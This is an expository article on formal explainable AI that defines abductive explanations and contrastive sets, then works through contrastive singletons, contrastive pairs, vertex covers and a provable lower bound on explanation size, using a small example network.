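# Contrastive singletons and contrastive pairs in explaining neural network decisions

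## Sets of features that guarantee a decision, and sets that can flip it

A neural network that classifies inputs, such as loan applications as approved or rejected, gives a decision without a reason. Formal explainability is the branch of explainable AI that looks for reasons that can be proved. Its basic object is the *abductive explanation*, or simply *explanation*, which is a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. The field also studies *contrastive sets*, which are sets of features whose change can flip the decision while the other features stay the same.

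Every explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If one feature can flip the decision alone, it belongs to every explanation. If two features can flip it only by changing together, every explanation contains at least one of them. In *Towards Formal XAI* (2022, published at TACAS 2023), Bassan and Katz named the one-feature sets *contrastive singletons* and the two-feature sets *contrastive pairs*, and used them to prove a lower bound on the number of features in any explanation of a network's decision.

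The word "abductive" comes from abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied abduction to neural networks, with the feature values as the hypotheses and the prediction as the observation.

### The classifier and the instance

A classifier is a function $N$ that assigns one class to each input. An input has $m$ features, indexed by $F = \{1, \dots, m\}$, and each feature $i$ has a set $D_i$ of allowed values. For a pixel, $D_i$ might be every brightness from 0 to 1. The set of allowed inputs, $X = D_1 \times \dots \times D_m$, contains every combination of these values. An *instance* is a pair $(v, c)$ of an input $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ and its class $c = N(v)$.

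Some work lets $D_i$ include every value the feature could take, while other work, such as *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks, allows only small perturbations around the actual input.

One tiny network will serve as the example throughout. It has five features, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, each with allowed values from 0 to 1, and a single neuron that computes

$$y = \max(0,\; 4a + 2b + c + d - 5.5).$$

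The network approves when $y$ is positive, that is, when $4a + 2b + c + d$ exceeds 5.5, and rejects otherwise. Feature $e$ has weight 0 and never matters. The input to explain has all five features at 1. Its weighted sum is 8, so the network approves. (Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, uses an even smaller network of the same build, with two inputs and a threshold of 0.5.)

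### Explanations

A set of features $E \subseteq F$ is an explanation of the instance $(v, c)$ when

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = c.$$

In words, every allowed input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $E$ gets class $c$. *Freeing* a feature means letting it take any allowed value, so $E$ is an explanation if freeing all the features outside $E$ at once cannot change the class.

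In the example, $\{a, b\}$ is an explanation. When $a$ and $b$ are 1, the sum is at least 6, because the other features cannot contribute less than 0. The set $\{b, c, d, e\}$ contains four of the five features but is not an explanation, because those four contribute only 4 and the input is rejected when $a = 0$.

The "for all" in the formula distinguishes these explanations from heuristic ones. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one, but no set that satisfies the formula could fit both.

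The set of all features always satisfies it, trivially, so the interest lies in the smaller sets. A *minimal explanation* stops being an explanation as soon as any one feature leaves it. Besides satisfying the formula above, it satisfies

$$\forall j \in E\;\, \exists y \in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E \setminus \{j\}} y_i = v_i\Big) \wedge N(y) \neq c.$$

A *minimum explanation* has the fewest features of any explanation. Every minimum explanation is minimal, since otherwise dropping a feature would give a smaller one, but a minimal explanation may not be minimum. In the example, $\{a, c, d\}$ is minimal with three features, while $\{a, b\}$ is minimum with two. Bassan and Katz illustrate the difference with a network of three binary inputs, where the first two features form a minimal explanation and the third is an explanation by itself.

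Short explanations are easier for people to take in. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) warn in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a physician who receives unnecessary conditions along with a diagnosis may overlook the symptoms that matter. Even decision trees, which are reputed to be transparent, can produce explanations with unnecessary conditions. In a tree for tic-tac-toe positions that Marques-Silva works through, the path to one decision tests five features, but two of them are enough to guarantee that decision.

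Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Marques-Silva writes "weak AXp" for any explanation and "AXp" for a minimal one. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, follows that usage and adds "mAXp" for a minimum one. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) lists "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for minimal explanations. But Bassan and Katz use "PI-explanation" for minimum ones, so a claim about PI-explanations can mean different things in different papers.

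### Contrastive sets

A set of features $C \subseteq F$ is contrastive when

$$\exists x \in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in F \setminus C} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge N(x) \neq c.$$

A set of features $C$ is contrastive if at least one allowed input differs from $v$ only on features in $C$ and gets another class. An explanation shows why the network made its decision, whereas a contrastive set shows why it did not make a different one, or what would have to change for it to do so.

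A set of features is contrastive if at least one change to those features alone flips the decision. As Ignatiev and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, contrastive sets enable a change of prediction but do not guarantee it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) glosses a contrastive set as one that, "if changed, is sufficient to change the prediction", which could be misread as saying that any change will do. In the example, $\{a\}$ is contrastive, but lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.9 leaves the sum at 7.6 and the approval intact. The decision flips only once $a$ falls to 0.375 or below.

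A contrastive set is minimal if removing any feature from it leaves a set that is not contrastive. Contrastive singletons are the minimal contrastive sets of size one, because the empty set is never contrastive (an input that differs from $v$ in no feature is $v$ itself). The set $\{a, e\}$ can flip the decision, but only because $a$ can do so alone. Bassan and Katz therefore define contrastive pairs as two-feature contrastive sets in which neither feature is a contrastive singleton. In the example, $\{b, c\}$ qualifies. Setting both features to 0 lowers the sum to 5 and the network rejects, whereas changing $b$ alone can lower it only to 6 and changing $c$ alone only to 7, neither of which flips the decision.

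A set of features can be both an explanation and contrastive, or neither. The set $\{a, b\}$ is both, because fixing it guarantees approval and freeing it lets the sum fall to 2. The set $\{c, d\}$ is neither, because fixing it secures only 2 of the 5.5 points needed and freeing it leaves at least 6. A set is an explanation exactly when the remaining features are not contrastive.

### Complements and supersets

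Let $E$ be the set of features outside $C$, so $E = F \setminus C$. The condition for $E$ to be an explanation is that every input agreeing with $v$ on $E$ gets class $c$. Its negation is that some input agreeing with $v$ on $E$ gets a different class, and this is word for word the condition for $C$ to be contrastive. Hence:

$$C \text{ is contrastive} \iff F \setminus C \text{ is not an explanation.}$$

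Izza and colleagues state this as a proposition and prove it by the negation just given. For example, the features outside the pair $\{b, c\}$ are $a$, $d$ and $e$, which together contribute 5. That is too little to guarantee approval, so $\{b, c\}$ is contrastive. The equivalence also determines how many sets are contrastive. Of the example's $2^5 = 32$ sets of features, 10 are explanations, so 22 are contrastive.

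Explanations are also *monotone*, meaning that adding features to an explanation leaves it an explanation. If $E$ is an explanation and $E'$ contains it, any input that agrees with $v$ on $E'$ also agrees with $v$ on $E$, so it gets class $c$. Contrastive sets are monotone too, because an input that flips the decision by changing only features in a set is still allowed when more features may change. Both facts hold for any classifier, including a network whose output rises and falls as a feature increases.

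Monotonicity makes minimality much easier to check. A minimal explanation has no proper subset that is an explanation, and a set of 20 features has over a million proper subsets. But if any of them is an explanation, so is a subset that lacks just one of the 20 features. Marques-Silva points out that it is therefore enough to test removing each feature on its own, which takes 20 tests. Monotonicity also means that a set is an explanation exactly when it contains a minimal explanation, so a list of the minimal explanations determines all the others.

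### The lists for the example network

No weight in the example is negative, so the worst value a freed feature can take is 0. A set is then an explanation exactly when its weights add up to more than 5.5.

A set without $a$ can total at most $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$ points, which is not enough, so every explanation contains $a$. A set with $a$ needs more than 1.5 further points. Feature $b$ alone supplies 2, and without $b$ the set needs both $c$ and $d$. The only minimal explanations are therefore $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$.

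For a contrastive set, the sum must fall from 8 to 5.5 or lower, so the freed weights must total at least 2.5. Freeing feature $a$ alone is enough. Without $a$, the set must include $b$, because $c$ and $d$ together free only 2. It must also include $c$ or $d$, because $b$ alone is not enough.

| Set | What it is | With the whole set | With one feature fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\{a, b\}$ | minimum explanation | fixed: sum at least 6 | without $a$: 2; without $b$: 4 |
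| $\{a, c, d\}$ | minimal explanation | fixed: sum at least 6 | without $a$: 2; without $c$ or $d$: 5 |
| $\{a\}$ | contrastive singleton | freed: sum can fall to 4 | nothing freed: 8 |
| $\{b, c\}$ | contrastive pair | freed: sum can fall to 5 | only $b$: 6; only $c$: 7 |
| $\{b, d\}$ | contrastive pair | freed: sum can fall to 5 | only $b$: 6; only $d$: 7 |

These lists can differ between instances, even for the same network. When every feature is 0, the network rejects the input. The minimal explanations of the rejection are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$, and the minimal contrastive sets are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$, so the two lists are swapped.

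They also depend on the exact values in the instance. With $b$ at 1, approval would be guaranteed for any $a$ above 0.875, but the explanation $\{a, b\}$ covers only $a = 1$. Izza and colleagues study richer explanations for decision trees, which attach a range of values to each feature.

### Testing a set with a solver

Mental arithmetic worked because the worst value of each freed feature was obvious. It usually is not obvious in a network with hidden layers, because the same feature can raise the output through one neuron and lower it through another, and which effect is larger may depend on the other features. Sampling cannot prove that a set of features guarantees the decision, since an untested input may change the decision even if a thousand sampled ones do not.

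A *verification query* can test whether $E$ is an explanation. It is given to a program that searches for a solution to a set of constraints or proves that none exists. Bassan and Katz write the query as a triple $\langle P, N, Q \rangle$, where $P$ is a condition on the input, $N$ is the network, and $Q$ is a condition on the output. For this test, $P$ fixes the features in $E$ at their actual values and leaves the rest free within their allowed values, and $Q$ requires a class other than $c$. A solution is therefore an allowed input that flips the decision.

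SAT, short for satisfiable, means that the solver has found such an input, so $E$ is not an explanation and, by the complement relation, the freed features form a contrastive set. UNSAT means that the solver has proved that no such input exists, so $E$ is an explanation and the freed features are not contrastive.

The network has to be written as a set of constraints before the solver can work on it. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) used an encoding for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, s)$ for a weighted sum $s$. The encoding writes each weighted sum as a linear equation and uses yes-or-no variables to select between the two cases of the maximum. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with mature solvers.

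In the example, the query for $\{a, b\}$ sets $a = b = 1$ and asks for a rejection, which requires

$$4 + 2 + c + d - 5.5 \le 0.$$

The left side is $0.5 + c + d$, which no allowed $c$ and $d$ can bring to 0, so the result is UNSAT. The query for $\{a, d, e\}$ requires $2b + c - 0.5 \le 0$, which $b = c = 0$ satisfies, so the result is SAT. The witness is a rejected input, which shows that $\{b, c\}$ is contrastive.

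A witness may change only some of the freed features, in which case those features alone form a contrastive set. For example, if the solver frees $b$, $c$ and $d$ and returns an input in which only $b$ and $c$ have changed, then $\{b, c\}$ is contrastive.

Showing that a set is an explanation takes one query. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that, by monotonicity, showing that the set is minimal takes one more query for each feature in it, and each of these must return SAT. For $\{a, b\}$, that makes three queries in all. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) observes that the queries for one decision share the network, the input and the class, and differ only in which features they fix.

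Anyone can check a SAT result by running the network on the witness, but an UNSAT result depends on the solver's reasoning being correct. The problem is NP-complete, so hard queries can take very long, and some verifiers may return "unknown", which proves nothing about the set. An UNSAT result is also a theorem about the network in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the same network can behave differently when it runs in floating-point arithmetic on actual hardware.

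## Contrastive singletons: one feature that every explanation must contain

In the example network, both minimal explanations of the approval, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$, contain $a$, which is also the only feature that can flip the approval alone. In every classifier, a feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to every explanation, which is the first lemma of Bassan and Katz. The converse also holds, so any feature that belongs to every explanation can flip the decision alone.

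### Why no explanation can omit a singleton

Suppose changing feature $i$ alone can flip the decision. Then some allowed input $x$ differs from $v$ only in feature $i$ and gets a class other than $c$. Let $E$ be any set of features that omits $i$. Then $x$ agrees with $v$ on every feature in $E$, so if $E$ were an explanation, $x would have to get class $c$. It gets another class, so $E$ is not an explanation.

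In the example, $x$ is the input with $a = 0$ and the other features at 1. Its weighted sum is 4, so the network rejects it. A set that omits $a$ leaves it free to change to 0, no matter which of the other four features the set fixes. This input therefore rules out all 16 sets that omit $a$, half of the 32 possible sets. With $m$ features, one such input rules out $2^{m-1}$ sets.

The converse also holds. If changing feature $i$ alone cannot flip the decision, then fixing all the other features guarantees the decision, so $F \setminus \{i\}$ is an explanation that omits $i$.

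*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) proves that some minimal explanation omits $i$ exactly when $F \setminus \{i\}$ is an explanation. If a minimal explanation omits $i$, then $F \setminus \{i\}$ contains that explanation, so it is also an explanation by monotonicity. Conversely, if $F \setminus \{i\}$ is an explanation, it contains a minimal one, which also omits $i$.

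A *necessary feature* is a feature that belongs to every explanation of the decision. Putting the two proofs together gives

$$i \text{ is necessary} \iff F \setminus \{i\} \text{ is not an explanation} \iff \{i\} \text{ is contrastive}.$$

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) states as a theorem that the first and last conditions are equivalent. Some papers define necessity over all explanations and others only over minimal ones, but *ExplAIner* notes that the two definitions agree. Every explanation contains a minimal one, so a feature in all the minimal explanations is in all the others too.

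### One query per feature

The equivalence lets us find every necessary feature without finding any explanations. For each feature, a verification query lets that feature vary and fixes all the others. SAT means that the feature is necessary, and UNSAT means that at least one explanation omits it. In the example, the network approves when the sum exceeds 5.5, and the five queries give the following results.

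| Feature freed | Lowest possible sum | Result | Necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 4 | SAT | yes |
| $b$ | 6 | UNSAT | no |
| $c$ | 7 | UNSAT | no |
| $d$ | 7 | UNSAT | no |
| $e$ | 8 | UNSAT | no |

Listing all the minimal explanations and finding the features they share would give the same result, but the list can be very long. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a vote among $n$ binary features, in which the class is 1 if at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of them are 1. When all $n$ features are 1, every set of $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ features is a minimal explanation. With 20 features, there are 184,756 minimal explanations. Twenty queries, one per feature, are enough to show that they have no feature in common, because changing any one feature leaves 19 votes for class 1 and only 10 are needed.

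With binary features there is not even any need for a solver. Only one other input differs from $v$ in feature $i$ alone, and running the network on it settles whether $i$ is necessary. For a pixel with 256 brightness levels, 255 runs would do. A continuous feature does need a solver, but the solver has only one free feature to deal with, and Bassan and Katz report that verifiers tend to answer such queries quickly. (In an image classifier, a contrastive singleton is a pixel that a "one-pixel attack" could use to change the class.)

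Huang and colleagues use a classifier with four binary features, small enough to check by hand. It outputs class 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, if $x_1$ and $x_4$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. Otherwise it outputs class 0. The input to explain is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, which gets class 0.

Changing feature 1 gives $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which gets class 1. Changing any other single feature leaves the class at 0, so feature 1 is the only necessary feature. With $x_1$ fixed at 0, class 1 requires both $x_3$ and $x_4$ to be 1, so also fixing either of them at 0 guarantees class 0. The minimal explanations are therefore $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{1, 4\}$, both of which contain feature 1.

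Which features are necessary depends on the whole input. If $x_2$ were 0 instead of 1, the class would still be 0, but changing feature 1 would no longer flip it, because $x_1 = 1$ only produces class 1 together with $x_2 = 1$ or $x_4 = 1$. The minimal explanations would then be $\{1, 3\}$, $\{1, 4\}$ and $\{2, 4\}$, which have no feature in common. In the original decision, the value of feature 2 therefore allows feature 1 to flip the class, even though feature 2 is in neither minimal explanation.

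### Being in some minimal explanation

A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Without the word "minimal", every feature would be relevant, because the set of all features is an explanation. In the classifier of Huang and colleagues, features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. In the example network, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are relevant and $e$ is irrelevant. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) points out that both necessity and relevance come from older work on logic-based abduction.

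The difference between the two notions matters when someone checks a model for bias. Suppose a bank wants to know whether gender affected a loan decision. If the query for gender returns SAT, changing gender alone could have flipped the decision. If it returns UNSAT, gender may still be relevant, like $b$ in the example, which cannot flip the approval alone but belongs to the minimum explanation. Ruling gender out of every minimal explanation is a much harder problem.

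Necessity is easy to test because one set decides it. If any explanation omits $i$, then by monotonicity the largest set without $i$ is an explanation too, so it is enough to test $F \setminus \{i\}$. Relevance has no such decisive set. In a set that is too small, nothing guarantees the decision, and in a set that is too large, $i$ may be superfluous. To show that $i$ is relevant, one has to find a set $E$ in between that is an explanation and stops being one when $i$ leaves it:

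$$\exists E \ni i:\quad E \text{ is an explanation, and } E \setminus \{i\} \text{ is not}.$$

Such a set $E$ need not be minimal, but Huang and colleagues prove that every minimal explanation inside it contains $i$. One without $i$ would lie inside $E \setminus \{i\}$, so by monotonicity $E \setminus \{i\}$ would be an explanation, which it is not.

In the example, the set $\{a, c, d\}$ shows that feature $c$ is relevant, because it guarantees 6 points with $c$ and only 5 without. Of the 16 sets that contain $c$, the only other one that shows this is $\{a, c, d, e\}$. The set $\{a, c\}$ does not, because it guarantees only 5 points, and neither does $\{a, b, c\}$, because it is still an explanation without $c$.

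Complexity theory makes the difference in difficulty precise. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether freeing some given features can flip a decision is in NP, because an input that flips the decision serves as the certificate. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether a set of features is an explanation is in coNP, because a "yes" is a claim about all allowed inputs and a single counterexample proves a "no".

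The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level higher. It contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any coNP question in one step. Relevance is in this class because the certificate for a "yes" is the set $E$, and checking it includes the coNP question of whether $E$ is an explanation. The difficulty comes from both the exponentially many candidates for $E$ and the hard check that each candidate may need.

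Huang and colleagues show that relevance for neural networks is in $\Sigma_2^P$, and Marques-Silva gives the matching lower bound, that it is at least as hard as any problem in that class. The lower bound holds because relevance was already known to be this hard for classifiers that are a logical "or" of "and" conditions, and a neural network can represent any such classifier. Eiter and Gottlob had earlier proved relevance $\Sigma_2^P$-complete in logic-based abduction, as *On the Complexity of Finding Second-Best Abductive Explanations* (2012) records. Most researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ is strictly larger than NP. If so, no efficient translation can turn every relevance question into a single verification query.

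The search is easier for some simpler classifiers. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm for *monotonic* classifiers, whose class never goes down when a feature goes up. (The example network is monotonic because none of its weights is negative.) Two runs of such a classifier are enough to check whether a set of features is an explanation, one with all the freed features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest.

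The algorithm repeatedly picks a candidate set that contains the feature in question. If the candidate is not an explanation, later candidates must include at least one of the features it left out. If it is an explanation and would still be one without the feature, later candidates must leave out at least one of its other features. If it is an explanation only with the feature, the feature is relevant and the search ends. If no candidates remain, the feature is irrelevant.

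### Irrelevant to one decision or to all of them

Bassan and colleagues compare questions about one decision with questions about every decision a network can make. Their results for networks with binary inputs include these:

| Question | For one decision | For every decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does fixing this set guarantee the class? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
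| Is this feature irrelevant? | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

The class $\Pi_2^P$ contains the problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ with their yes and no answers swapped, just as coNP does for NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it.

The last row is surprising because it is easier to prove a feature irrelevant to every decision than to prove it irrelevant to one. This is because every feature is either necessary for at least one input or irrelevant to all of them. A feature that is a contrastive singleton for some input is necessary there, and therefore relevant. If it is not a singleton for any input, changing it alone never changes the class, so the network's decisions do not depend on it. To find out which case holds, we only need to check whether two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different classes, without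 searching through sets of features.

In the example, $b$ is not necessary for approval when every feature is 1. But if $c$ and $d$ are 0 and $a$ and $b$ are 1, the sum is 6 and the network still approves. Setting $b$ to 0 then lowers the sum to 4, so $b$ is necessary for that input. Feature $e$ is not necessary for any input.

### Necessary features may not be enough

The necessary features together often do not form an explanation. In the example, $a$ is the only necessary feature, and $\{a\}$ is not an explanation.

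The necessary features form an explanation exactly when the decision has only one minimal explanation. Let $S$ be the set of necessary features, which every minimal explanation contains. If $S$ is itself an explanation, no minimal explanation can contain anything more, so $S$ is the only one. Conversely, if there is only one minimal explanation, every explanation contains it, so all its features are necessary and it equals $S$.

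Once the singletons are known, it can therefore be worth running one more query that fixes all of them and frees every other feature. If the result is UNSAT, the singletons are the minimum explanation and the search can stop. If it is SAT, there are at least two minimal explanations.

Marques-Silva gives an example of the first outcome, a classifier with four features where the minimal contrastive sets are $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$ and the only minimal explanation is $\{1, 4\}$. Both features are necessary, and fixing them together guarantees the decision, but fixing only one does not, because changing the other can still flip it. *FAME* mentions the extreme case, in which changing any single feature flips the prediction, so the only explanation is the entire input. A classifier that tests whether an odd number of its binary features are 1 behaves this way on every input.

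At the other extreme, a decision may have no necessary feature. In another example by Huang and colleagues, the class is 1 when at least two of the first three features are 1, and a fourth feature has no effect. In the instance being explained, all four features are 1. Changing any one of the first three leaves the other two at 1, so the class stays 1 and there is no contrastive singleton. The minimal explanations are $\{1, 2\}$, $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, and no feature appears in all three.

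The votes still matter, because freeing any two of them allows the class to change. Each UNSAT result shows only that one particular feature can be freed without changing the class while all the others stay fixed.

### Features that suffice alone

A feature can also be sufficient on its own without being necessary. When the example network rejects the input with every feature at 0, $\{a\}$ is a minimal explanation, but so is $\{b, c\}$, so $a$ is not necessary. Raising $a$ to 1 while the other features stay at 0 gives a sum of only 4, so changing $a$ alone does not flip the decision.

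Feature $a$ belongs to every contrastive set because it suffices alone for the rejection, just as a contrastive singleton belongs to every explanation. To see why, suppose that $\{i\}$ is an explanation and that a set $C$ omits $i$. Changing only the features in $C$ leaves $i$ at its actual value, which guarantees the class, so $C$ cannot be contrastive. The minimal contrastive sets for the rejection are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$, and both contain $a$. Turning the rejection into an approval therefore requires changing $a$, but changing $a$ alone is not enough.

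The converse holds here too. If fixing $i$ alone does not guarantee the class, then changing the other features can produce a different class, so $F \setminus \{i\}$ is a contrastive set that does not contain $i$.

If one feature suffices alone, no other feature can be a contrastive singleton, because every contrastive set must contain the sufficient feature. A feature that is both sufficient and necessary is the only minimal explanation. In Marques-Silva's two-input network, which outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.5, $x_1$ is such a feature for the input $(1, 0)$. Changing $x_1$ to 0 flips the output, and no value of $x_2$ can flip it while $x_1$ stays at 1. For the input $(1, 1)$, each feature suffices alone, so every contrastive set must contain both. Changing only one feature therefore cannot flip the output, and neither is necessary.

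## Contrastive pairs and the lower bound on explanation size

The example network approves when $4a + 2b + c + d$ exceeds 5.5, and the input to explain has every feature set to 1. Only $a$ is a contrastive singleton, but $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$ are contrastive pairs. Every explanation must contain at least one feature from each pair, so $a$ alone cannot explain the approval.

### Why every explanation meets every contrastive set

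The rule holds for contrastive sets of any size. If $E$ is an explanation of an instance $(v, c)$ and $C$ is a contrastive set for it, then

$$E \cap C \neq \emptyset.$$

To prove this, suppose $E$ and $C$ share no features. Because $C$ is contrastive, some allowed input $x$ differs from $v$ only on features in $C$ and gets a class other than $c$. None of those features is in $E$, so $x$ agrees with $v$ on all of $E$. If $E$ were an explanation, $x$ would have to get class $c$, so $E$ is not an explanation.

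When $C$ has one feature, this is the earlier argument about singletons. Bassan and Katz state the two-feature case as their second lemma and note that it generalizes to larger sets.

In the example, the input with $b = c = 0$ and the other features at 1 is a witness for $\{b, c\}$. It rules out every set that omits both $b$ and $c$, which is 8 of the 32 possible sets. A witness for a pair always rules out a quarter of the sets, and one for a singleton rules out half. Together, the witnesses for $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$ rule out 22 sets, and the remaining 10 are exactly the explanations.

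An explanation needs only one feature from a contrastive pair. Flipping the decision through the pair requires changing both features, so fixing either one prevents the flip. For example, the explanation $\{a, b\}$ omits $c$ and $d$, and $\{a, c, d\}$ omits $b$.

An explanation may still contain both members of a contrastive pair, because each may be needed for a different pair. In the vote among three features from Huang and colleagues, where two votes are enough, any two features form a contrastive pair. The minimal explanation $\{1, 2\}$ is itself such a pair, since it needs feature 1 to include a member of $\{1, 3\}$ and feature 2 to include a member of $\{2, 3\}$.

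### Features that back each other up

Changing only one feature of a contrastive pair cannot flip the decision, so a test that changes one feature at a time cannot detect the pair.

In logical terms, a singleton is an "and" and a pair is an "or". Let each letter stand for the statement that a set fixes that feature. Every explanation of the approval then satisfies

$$a \wedge (b \vee c) \wedge (b \vee d).$$

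Multiplying this out gives $(a \wedge b) \vee (a \wedge c \wedge d)$, so the minimal explanations are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$. The formula gives exactly the minimal explanations here because the example has no minimal contrastive set with more than two features. In general, every explanation satisfies the formula, but some sets that satisfy it may not be explanations.

The earlier vote among 20 binary features, in which 10 votes are enough, is an extreme case. Changing one or two features leaves at least 18 votes, so there are no contrastive singletons or pairs and the formula imposes no condition, even though every explanation needs 10 features.

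Whether one feature can back up another depends on the values of the remaining features. If $d$ were 0 in the example input, the sum would be 7 and the network would still approve, but lowering $b$ to 0 would reduce the sum to 5 and reverse the decision. Feature $b$ would then be a contrastive singleton, even with $c$ still at 1. In the original input, $c$ can back up $b$ only in combination with $d$.

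A contrastive pair also shows that both of its features are relevant, which is usually hard to determine. A feature is relevant if removing it from some explanation leaves a set that is no longer an explanation. Suppose $\{i, j\}$ is a contrastive pair. Since $j$ is not a contrastive singleton, $F \setminus \{j\}$ is an explanation. Removing $i$ from it leaves $F \setminus \{i, j\}$, which is not an explanation because $\{i, j\}$ is contrastive. So $i$ is relevant, and by the same argument so is $j$.

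A contrastive pair can settle whether gender affected the bank's loan decision. Suppose that changing gender and income together can flip the decision, but changing either alone cannot. Three queries are enough to establish this, which proves that gender belongs to at least one minimal explanation. Finding no such pair would not show that gender is irrelevant. In the 20-feature vote, for example, every feature is relevant but none is in a pair.

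### Drawing the pairs as a graph

The number of features the pairs require can be found from a graph. Its points are the features that are not singletons, and an edge joins two points when they form a contrastive pair. In the example, the edges are $b$–$c$ and $b$–$d$, and $e$ has no edge. A *vertex cover* is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. Every explanation contains at least one feature from each pair, so its non-singleton features form a vertex cover. An explanation therefore has at least as many non-singleton features as there are points in a *minimum vertex cover*, a vertex cover with the fewest points.

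The lower bound uses the size of the minimum vertex cover rather than the number of pairs, because one feature can cover several pairs. The example has two pairs, but $b$ is in both, so the minimum vertex cover is $\{b\}$, which has size one. If a feature formed pairs with a hundred others, it could cover all hundred pairs by itself.

The vote among three features gives a triangle. Each feature misses the edge between the other two, but any two features touch all three edges. The minimum vertex cover therefore has two features, although there are three pairs.

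### Adding singletons and pairs

Let $S$ be the set of contrastive singletons, $P$ the set of contrastive pairs, and $\tau(P)$ the size of a minimum vertex cover of the graph of pairs. Then every explanation $E$ satisfies

$$|E| \ge |S| + \tau(P).$$

The explanation $E$ contains every singleton, which accounts for $|S|$ features. It also contains at least one feature from every pair. Since no pair contains a singleton, these features lie outside $S$, and there are at least $\tau(P)$ of them. Therefore $|E| \ge |S| + \tau(P)$. This holds for every explanation, including the minimum one, which gives the lower bound of Bassan and Katz.

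In the example, $|S| = 1$ and $\tau(P) = 1$, so every explanation has at least two features. The set $\{a, b\}$ is an explanation with two features, so it is a minimum explanation.

The two terms can be added only because the definition of a pair excludes singletons. Without that exclusion, $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$, $\{a, d\}$ and $\{a, e\}$ would also count as pairs, since changing $a$ alone can flip the decision. The smallest cover of the larger graph would then be $\{a, b\}$, which has two features, and adding the one singleton would count $a$ twice and give a false lower bound of 3.

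Contrastive sets of three features can share features with pairs, so their contribution to the lower bound cannot be added in the same way. The appendix of Bassan and Katz gives a general formula with a separate term for each size of set, which can produce a bound that is too high. If the minimal contrastive sets were $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d, e\}$, the terms would add up to 2, but $b$ belongs to both sets, so the correct bound is 1. Pairs and larger sets have to be included in the same calculation.

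The bound remains valid when the search for singletons and pairs is incomplete. Leaving out an edge can't make the minimum vertex cover larger, so a solver that runs out of time on some pairs can only weaken the bound. The search may also miss some singletons. If it misses a singleton $a$, it may record $\{a, b\}$ as a pair, but every explanation still contains a feature from $\{a, b\}$. The proof only requires that no recorded pair contains a recorded singleton.

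The lower bound is easier to trust than the explanation because it depends only on SAT results, which anyone can check, while the explanation depends on an UNSAT result, which is harder to check.

The tightness of the bound depends on the decision. The bound is exact when the singletons and some minimum vertex cover together form an explanation, as $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ do. It is also exact for the vote among three features, where it equals 2. For the 20-feature vote, the bound is 0, while the minimum explanation has 10 features.

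### The approximation ratio

Any explanation that a search finds gives an upper bound on the size of the minimum explanation. Dividing its size by the lower bound gives the *approximation ratio*:

$$\text{approximation ratio} = \frac{\text{size of the explanation found}}{\text{proved lower bound}}.$$

Bassan and Katz give an example in which an explanation has 7 features and the lower bound is 5. A minimum explanation must then have 5, 6 or 7 features, so the given explanation is at most $7/5$ times as large as the minimum.

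In the example, suppose a search starts with all five features fixed and frees one at a time, keeping a feature free if the approval is still guaranteed. If it tries $b$ first, the others guarantee a sum of 6, so $b$ stays free. Freeing $c$ or $d$ as well would reduce the guaranteed sum to 5, so both stay fixed. The search can also free $e$ but not $a$. It ends with $\{a, c, d\}$, and the ratio is $3/2$.

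The explanation $\{a, c, d\}$ is minimal, so no single feature can be removed from it. Only the lower bound indicates that a smaller explanation might exist. A search that tries removing $e$, $d$ and $c$ before $b$ ends with $\{a, b\}$ and a ratio of $2/2 = 1$, which proves that this explanation is minimum.

A high ratio of explanation size to lower bound does not prove that the explanation is too large. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 exactly when one special feature is 1 and at least 10 of 20 other binary features are 1. In the input being explained, all 21 features are 1. The special feature is the only singleton and there are no pairs, so the lower bound is 1. Every minimal explanation contains the special feature and ten others, so the ratio is 11 even though no smaller explanation exists.

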